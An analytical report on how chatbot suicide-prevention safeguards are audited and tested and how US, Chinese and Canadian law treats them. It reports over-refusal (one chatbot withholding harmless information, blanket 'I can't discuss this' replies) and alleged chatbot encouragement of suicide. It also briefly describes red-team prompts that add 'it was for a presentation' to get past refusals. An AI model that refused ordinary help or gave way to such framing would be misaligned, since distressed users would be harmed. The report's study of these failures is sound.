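The results are good evidence for having two layers. The classifier missed all 80 of the cases that the psychologists confirmed, which is at least 15% of the real cases the judge found, but the chatbot offered crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had set up a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered help.

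### The conversations nobody read

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of these conversations, and leaving those out raises the rate to at least 0.56%.

A bigger problem is that the psychologists read none of the other 19,200 conversations. If the judge and the app both overlooked a hint, the audit counted that conversation as safe. This could easily happen, because both rely on language models, which tend to have trouble with indirect signs. If one in 1,000 of the unread conversations contained a missed case, there would be about 19 failures on top of the three the audit found. The researchers acknowledge that their figure is a lower bound.

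The December result may also look better than September's because the rule for sending conversations to the psychologists was stricter. Conversations that the judge flagged in only one or two of its four readings went to the psychologists in September but not in December. Many of the misses are probably among these uncertain cases.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would have helped. When reviewers find no misses in *n* randomly chosen conversations, a standard approximation gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

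**Highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

If the psychologists had read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing, they could have been fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken 250 hours, which would have been feasible for a company.

The audit also counted a conversation as a success whenever the classifier had caught it, because the banner should then have appeared. The psychologists did not check what the chatbot wrote beside the banner, and the audit did not measure whether users contacted anyone. Giving a user in London the American helpline number would presumably have counted as a success too. The researchers also did not measure the app's false alarms. People who are most worried about privacy may have refused to share their chats, and they may disclose danger differently from those who agreed.

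### Why the test prompts gave worse results

Stamatis and colleagues also gave Ash's chatbot, without its classifier, four published sets of test prompts. They gave the same prompts to several OpenAI models:

| Test | Ash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about suicide directly | 11.3% | 60.2% |
| Harmful replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm | 0.4% | 29.0% |
| Harmful replies after the user added that it was for a presentation | 10.0% | 23.0% |
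| Unsafe replies to plainly dangerous requests | 0.05% | 0% |
| Unsafe replies to repeated attempts to get around a refusal about suicide | 0.09% | 1.1% |

The researchers rightly conclude that test prompts can give an inaccurate picture of how a chatbot performs in real use, but their comparison does not show how inaccurate. The tests mostly measured whether the chatbot gave information it should have withheld, while the audit measured whether it offered crisis resources. A reply that does both would count as a success in the audit. The tests also contain a far higher share of alarming messages than ordinary use does, and they left out Ash's second layer of protection.

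The first row isn't a true failure rate, because some of its 30 questions are harmless, such as how many people die by suicide each year, and one asks how to help a suicidal friend. Ash answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, whereas GPT-5.2 answered all of them. Both answered the most dangerous questions about 0.2% of the time. Much of Ash's apparent advantage therefore came from withholding ordinary information, which could frustrate a worried friend.

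GPT-5.2's results also show how much a score depends on the choice of test. The model gave harmful replies to 29% of one set of prompts about suicide and self-harm and to none of another.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test, replaces fixed prompts with conversations that develop as the chatbot replies. Belli and colleagues describe the current version, which has three steps:

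1. A language model plays 100 invented users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how openly they disclose them. Each has two separate conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns.
2. An AI judge rates each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. On each of these, the chatbot can get "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm".
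3. The software reports what share of the relevant conversations got each rating.

The ten users at no risk are included to catch false alarms. Simulated users may also leave if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer, and many leave in apparent frustration. In early versions, they thanked the chatbot profusely and wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time, which people in crisis rarely do.

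To check the AI judge, Bentley and colleagues had six Spring Health clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, and three other models used as judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Adding the judge to the clinicians as another rater left agreement almost unchanged, at 0.76.

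The judge is less reliable at recognising the worst replies. The clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm" 106 times, and the four judge models each missed between 16 and 24 of those. The main judge was too lenient about as often as it was too harsh, so its averages may be roughly right even when it is wrong about individual conversations. It is therefore more useful for comparing models than for certifying that a particular conversation was safe.

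The clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often when one chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". All six had the same employer and training, so outside clinicians might disagree more.

The simulated users were a weaker part of the test. Clinicians' ratings of them matched the intended level of suicide risk 72% of the time, but the intended openness only 37% of the time. A test that cannot reliably simulate people who only hint at danger may miss chatbots' worst failures. The validated version also had only ten simulated users, all adults. Spring Health has since changed the simulation, and Bentley and colleagues say newer versions need their own validation.

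The clinicians' ratings do help to show where chatbots go wrong. Clinicians marked GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 down for failing to notice a risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53% they marked them down for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or safe. A company that measured only whether its chatbot noticed risks would have missed this failure to ask.

### What the companies' own rates are a share of

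In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended about 91% of the time in tests on suicide and self-harm. The test conversations were difficult, and an AI grader checked the replies against OpenAI's own rules. Because the tests did not measure replies to real users, the remaining 9% cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week receive a bad reply.

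OpenAI builds such tests around conversations that its existing models handle badly, so an older model is almost bound to score low. This helps explain another result from the same month, in which OpenAI scored the August 2025 version of its default model at 27.3% on difficult mental health conversations and the October version at 92.6%. The improvement may have been large, but the first figure does not mean that ChatGPT had been failing three-quarters of distressed users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says the update reduced inadequate replies by 65 to 80%, but a relative reduction does not show how many remained.

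Those results are now history, because OpenAI has replaced the model several times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives these rates of replies that did not break its rules:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, last reply only | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, every reply in a long simulated chat | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
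| Mental health, every reply in a long simulated chat | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance, every reply in a long simulated chat | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

The 90.1% is a share of messages, not conversations. The share of 20-reply chats that contain a violation could be 88% if every reply carries the same independent risk, or only about 10% if the violations are concentrated in a few very bad chats. OpenAI could resolve this by also publishing that share. The score also measures only whether a reply broke a rule, not whether it included the steps that clinicians asked for in DistressBench.

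The fall from 96.7% to 90.1% was statistically significant, but OpenAI says it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the new model online. The simulated users may be harsher than real ones, since OpenAI designed them to be adversarial, or the online measurements may not be sensitive enough to detect an increase. OpenAI released the model before explaining the difference, which it says it will investigate.

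OpenAI's next major model seems to be better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety evaluations. Some of these use conversations like the student's, in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on these evaluations and also ran them with safety information from earlier chats.

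Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, replied appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved a clear risk. The requests were synthetic messages with no earlier conversation, so this figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's rates for long chats. Anthropic runs these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that its Claude app adds to every conversation.

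Anthropic's newer results are less consistently good. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to the Claude app's system prompt had largely fixed this. Those changes protect people who use the app, but not necessarily those who use the models through another company's product. In September, Anthropic described the safety results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

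Both companies deserve credit for publishing results that make their newer models look worse. But they write the tests, choose the cases and set the grading rules. Their main figures also leave out safeguards that users encounter, so a model's score could make the product look worse or better than it is.

### From test scores to harm prevented

Test scores can show that an update made a model worse or that a chatbot is capable of a particular failure, but not how many people a safeguard saved. That number depends on how often real users say the kinds of things in the tests, whether they act on the reply, and what would have happened to them without the safeguard.

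The best way to find out would be a randomised trial of two reasonable responses, such as a plain helpline number and a short exercise followed by the number, so that nobody goes without help. The number of participants needed depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Change to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| User contacts a crisis service | From 40% to 49% | About 475 |
| User attempts suicide within a month | From 10 to 8 in every 10,000 | About 350,000 |

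These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The first row resembles the effect in the first Koko trial, and the second is invented. OpenAI has enough users for the larger trial, but it would also have to learn what happened to 700,000 people. When Koko followed up with its participants after a few hours, only 41% answered.

Companies will probably have to rely on short-term outcomes, such as whether the user reached a person and how distressed they were the next day. These are much better measures than the number of crisis banners shown, but they are still substitutes for tracking suicide attempts, since someone can reach a crisis line and get little help. With users' consent, researchers could link a smaller group's chats to health records to check whether these outcomes predict later suicide attempts.

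### What outside auditors would need to see

Transluce has had unusually good access for an outside evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for support, which made its simulated conversations about mental health crises more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let it study how the finished apps differ from the bare models that outsiders usually test. But simulations cannot measure how many real cases the apps miss or what happens to the people involved.

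To check that, an auditor would need:

- a random sample of real conversations, including ones that no system flagged;
- records of every score, threshold, banner, human review and alert, with the times;
- the finished apps, including the versions in use when something went wrong;
- the companies' test conversations, grading instructions and unpublished results;
- data on completed handoffs and follow-up, with the help of crisis lines.

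The random sample is the most important item and the most intrusive, because strangers would read people's private chats. Asking for consent, as Slingshot AI did, respects users but may exclude the people with the most to hide. As a reasonable compromise, the company could remove names and other identifying details, then let a small number of clinicians read the chats on its own secure computers without taking copies.

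The auditor should choose the sample and decide in advance what counts as a miss. The company could check the report for private information before publication, but should not be able to stop the auditor from publishing the number of missed cases.

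## What the law requires of chatbot companies

From July 2027, California will require companies with companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They will not have to report how many users needed a referral and never got one, or whether anyone who got one reached a helper. Most chatbot laws so far share this weakness because they require safeguards but little evidence that the safeguards work. Courts can examine what a safeguard did in a particular case, but lawsuits usually start after someone has died.

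### California and New York

New York passed the first US law specifically on chatbots, and California followed a few months later. *AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors* (Allmann, 2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, reports that at least seven other states then modelled proposals on California's law. In autumn 2026, New York and California added stricter rules for users under 18, and California named its new law after Adam Raine.

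| Law | In force | Chatbots and users covered | Main duty in a crisis | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a human relationship; all ages | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm; referral | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Systems capable of meeting social needs; all ages | A protocol against suicide content; referral | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
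| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Mostly July 2027 | As SB 243; under 18 | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct access to a crisis line if danger is imminent | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child; harmed children and their parents |
| New York, Article 48 | January 2027 | Nearly all conversational AI; under 18 | None, but a ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

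General assistants could fall outside the older New York law. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York State Legislature, 2025), which created Article 47, defines an "AI companion" as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could use either the definition or the exclusion to argue that its product isn't covered.

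California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are pressing states for wording that exempts some of their key products.

Allmann argues that lawmakers should not separate companion apps from general assistants, because people confide in both and the same technology creates the risks. A law that covered only companion apps would not have applied to Grok, even though those apps' poor results in the MIRROR-Eval test might seem to justify special rules for them.

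The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) forbids companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law has better wording on detection, because it requires "reasonable efforts" to notice such users. But neither of these older laws defines a "protocol", sets a minimum sensitivity for the detector, or sets a maximum delay before the referral.

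Both crisis duties also cover only suicide and self-harm. They do not apply when a user threatens a neighbour, describes a stroke or has delusions like those Jonathan Gavalas allegedly had.

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 had stronger reporting requirements. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it required regular outside audits and counts of how often the company had detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot had raised the subject itself. Lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters, according to a later analysis by the Legislature. The final law requires companies to report the number of referral notices and describe their protocols. A high number of notices might mean that a company detects suicidal thoughts well, that it has many false alarms, or that a few users saw the same notice repeatedly.

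### One conversation under two laws

Suppose the student with a plan for Thursday is 20 and is talking to a general assistant. If she lives in New York, the company may owe her nothing under Article 47, because its product may not count as an AI companion. Even if both states' laws cover the chatbot, they clearly require very little:

| What happens | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
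| She says her parents would be better off without the cost of her | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| She says she would be happy not to wake up | Referral | Referral |
| She names Thursday | Referral | Referral |
| She says she won't phone anyone | No specific further step | No specific further step |
| Thursday comes | No follow-up | No follow-up; the referrals go into the annual count |

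A banner with the 988 number, shown when she talks about not waking up and again when she names Thursday, would probably satisfy both laws. But she needs someone to ask about the plan, help her get through the night and bring in another person, which a banner can't do. The company would not have to find out whether she contacted anyone.

Both laws could be read to require more than a referral, because each says the protocol includes one but is not limited to it. New York also requires reasonable efforts at "addressing" suicidal thoughts, and its attorney general could argue that repeating a hotline number to someone who has refused to call does not address those thoughts. Until a court or regulator accepts that argument, companies have little legal reason to do more than refer.

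### If the student were 17

Adam's Law adds a second level of response for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law, which CalMatters (2026) publishes in its bill database, is weaker. If the company determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things:

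- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notice;
- give the child a direct way to reach 988 or a similar crisis line.

A company can therefore comply without telling any parent. It must notify one, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on the child's conversations with the chatbot. The exception for dangerous homes and the notice to the child are sensible. But the duty depends on what the company "determines", so a company that never looks for imminent threats might never trigger it. A company could also decide on Sunday night that a plan for Thursday isn't imminent.

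By default, the law limits a child's use of a companion chatbot to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. In the example, more than an hour passes between the student's remark about not waking up and her message about Thursday, so the limit would have closed the chat before she disclosed the plan. Shorter sessions might still protect many children, given the evidence that safeguards can weaken in long chats. But the law makes no exception for a child in crisis, and only a parent with a linked account can change the limit.

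The changeover may also leave a gap. When Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, it removes the break reminders that SB 243 requires every three hours for known minors, but most of its replacements do not start until that July.

Adam's Law brings back outside audits. Large companies must have one by 2029 and then every two years, and they can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor records how the company tested its safeguards and checks whether it followed its policies. The law does not require the auditor to read a random sample of chats, and the public will see only a summary of the audit. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most makers of companion apps, including some whose products did worst in the tests.

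New York's new law, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, so general assistants can't easily escape it. It forbids these systems to promote suicide to minors, encourage secrecy or discourage minors from seeking help from professionals or suitable adults. These bans would cover much of what families have alleged in court.

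Two of its other bans could hinder good crisis care. One prohibits unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The student's wish not to wake up would surely justify asking her about suicide, but a message the next day to ask how she is might break the rule. The other prohibits using anything the chatbot learned about a minor's mental health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If the student opened a new chat and asked for help with a note to her sister, the chatbot apparently could not consider her plan.

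OpenAI's safety summaries are designed for that situation. California's restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general can write regulations to carry out the state's law, and one of the first should clarify this point. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who warns that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined.

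### Other states and Congress

Allmann found that by the end of July 2026, governors had signed 16 of the roughly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Most proposals require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, refer people in crisis to help, report to the state and give minors stronger protection. Attorneys general usually enforce these rules, often with few staff and little technical expertise.

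Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 law requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI service. In *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026), the crisis-line organisation Lines for Life welcomes Oregon's law as a way of connecting teenagers in crisis to human care.

Lawmakers have focused on minors for political reasons as well as to protect them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety. Adults have gained less protection as a result. Zane Shamblin was 23, so none of the stricter new rules in California or New York would have applied to him.

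Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. Allmann lists four bills:

| Bill | Status in August 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House | Crisis resources and three-hourly break reminders for minors |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Introduced | Crisis referral policy for minors; a four-year study; blocks state laws on the same matters |
| GUARD Act | Introduced | Bars minors from AI companions; no chatbot may encourage minors towards suicide or violence |
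| CHATBOT Act | Introduced | No advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence |

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. A federal law might not strengthen protection. If the SAFE BOTs Act replaced California's rules with a referral policy and a break reminder, children there could lose the audits and their right to sue under Adam's Law.

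### A human takeover in China, a missing duty in Canada

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published much more demanding draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user explicitly stated an intention to die by suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would have to collect those contact details when minors and elderly people registered. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and would not be allowed to obstruct users who wanted to leave.

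The draft may change before it becomes final, but it includes two requirements that the Californian and New York laws do not. A person must join the chat, and the contact duty applies to adults as well as children. This would be expensive. If staff spent half an hour with each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI would need about 15,000 full-time workers, even with no false alarms. The duty to contact someone could also deter some users from confiding in the chatbot.

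In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante wrote in May 2026 that no Canadian law clearly required an AI company to report a dangerous user. She contrasts this with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and with health professionals, who must report serious threats.

The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George proposed banning children under 16 from using AI tools. That rule would not have applied to the shooter, who was 17 when OpenAI banned her account. Giansante instead wants Parliament to create an enforceable duty to report. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed with OpenAI's chief executive having Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether the police should be told.

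Canadian banks send reports of suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses them before deciding what to pass to the police. A similar agency could do the same with reports of threats made to chatbots. However, banks can face penalties for failing to report, which encourages them to report too much. A chatbot company facing similar penalties might report thousands of harmless users, such as novelists writing violent scenes.

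### How lawsuits treat a missing safeguard

Families do not need a chatbot law to sue. Most of the lawsuits over deaths rely on older rules about dangerous products and careless conduct:

| Legal theory | What the family has to show | How it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was less safe than users would expect, or its design risks outweighed its benefits | Software flagged a suicide plan, and nothing followed |
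| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care and did not act as a reasonable company would | Staff knew that safeguards failed and released the product anyway |
| Failure to warn | The company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users | Nobody told parents that protection could weaken in long chats |

The family also has to show that the failure caused the death. The theories treat a missing safeguard differently. In a design case, the family can point to an alternative the company could have built, such as an alert to a parent. In California, the court may also consider safeguards the company added later, because the state's ban on using later repairs as evidence does not apply to strict product liability (*Ault v. International Harvester*, 1974). Federal courts generally exclude such evidence.

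Negligence is harder to prove when the only complaint is that the chatbot failed to refer someone to help. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. A chatbot company could rely on that ruling, but unlike the pastors, it sells a product to millions of people. SB 243 also now creates the duty to refer that the court declined to impose.

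The most important early ruling came in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

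In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it on undisclosed terms, along with lawsuits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* mentioned the settlements as the state's own bill advanced. A settlement can compensate a family but sets no precedent, so Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view.

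Companies have four main defences:

**Causation.** OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT. This defence is stronger against a claim that a chatbot failed to refer someone to a crisis service than against a claim that its encouragement caused a death. Of the respondents in the first Koko trial who would not otherwise have used a crisis service, about 15% did so because of the short exercise, assuming the exercise put nobody off seeking help. A family usually has to show that a safeguard would more likely than not have made the difference, and 15% is far below that threshold.

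**Misuse.** OpenAI also argued in the Raine case that Raine had broken its terms, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. But a manufacturer normally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will ignore terms of service.

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them. Allmann notes that courts have upheld a right to listen to contentious material. The argument is stronger against a rule about what a chatbot may discuss than against a requirement to check a user's age or act when a conversation is flagged.

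**Platform immunity.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. It protects a forum that hosts a user's post, but it fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court also refused to apply Section 230 to a claim about an app's design. Since January 2026, a California law has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

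States can avoid part of the causation problem by suing under consumer protection laws, which usually let them challenge deceptive practices without proving what caused a particular death. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Levy reports that eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from detecting dangerous conversations. The 377 flags in the Raine complaint are damaging because OpenAI's software allegedly recorded them and nobody acted. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer if it doesn't record such flags. This is a good reason for statutes to require detection, as New York's Article 47 does.

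### Could fixed duties make chatbots worse?

The main objection to these laws is that they make guesses legally binding. For example, the California State Assembly's bill *AB 1988* (2026) would have suspended a user's account, pending human review, if the user said several times within 72 hours that they intended to harm themselves or others. The aim was to interrupt rumination and encourage the user to seek help. But the student makes several such statements in one evening, and the law would have cut off the only conversation in which she was making them. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled the final committee hearing in June. It did not become law.

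Another worry is that companies will avoid liability by refusing to discuss suicide or by excluding young people altogether. In a statement quoted by Newsday, Governor Gavin Newsom said he vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2025 because he feared it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. Industry groups made similar complaints about New York's bill. Sepe (2026), in a technology trade association's submission, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, warned that vague definitions would discourage AI that benefits young people. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* said an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from useful tools.

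These groups represent companies that would bear the cost, but the incentive they describe is real, because excluding children is much cheaper than admitting them. Under Adam's Law, a company that excludes children has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, while one that admits them takes on the crisis protocol, time limits, parental controls and audits. If a company excludes children, a teenager who gets past its age check would receive only the protection that SB 243 gives to adults.

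The older laws require only a referral, so a chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with "I can't discuss this" and a phone number complies with the letter of them, even though it may leave the user feeling rejected. The law currently treats this reply the same as a careful conversation that ends with the user texting a counsellor, which is an argument for requiring more of companies.

Allmann argues that waiting for better evidence also does harm. She says that voluntary promises failed to make social media safe, and that the shortage of public data delayed action there. She would have Virginia require companies to report incidents and then review the law's results after a year. Her argument is persuasive for duties that cost little and are unlikely to hurt anyone, such as referring users to a crisis line. Lines for Life cites a 2026 study that linked the launch of the 988 crisis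 line to 11% fewer youth suicide deaths than projected. The study did not test referrals from chatbots, but it gives some reason to think that 988 helps.

The case for legislating before there is trial evidence is much weaker for duties that cut users off, restrict safety questions or bring a human into every alarming chat. A legislature could require a randomised trial before imposing any of these, and in the meantime specify the result instead of the method. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a set of proposals by researchers at several universities, recommends that chatbots "effectively transfer" users in crisis, that companies report how well their systems perform, and that outside auditors have access to the models. A law built on those proposals could require a company to publish figures on missed cases and completed handoffs, but let it choose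 between a banner, a short exercise and a live transfer. A company whose chatbot refused all talk of suicide would then have to show how many of the people it turned away had reached anyone else.
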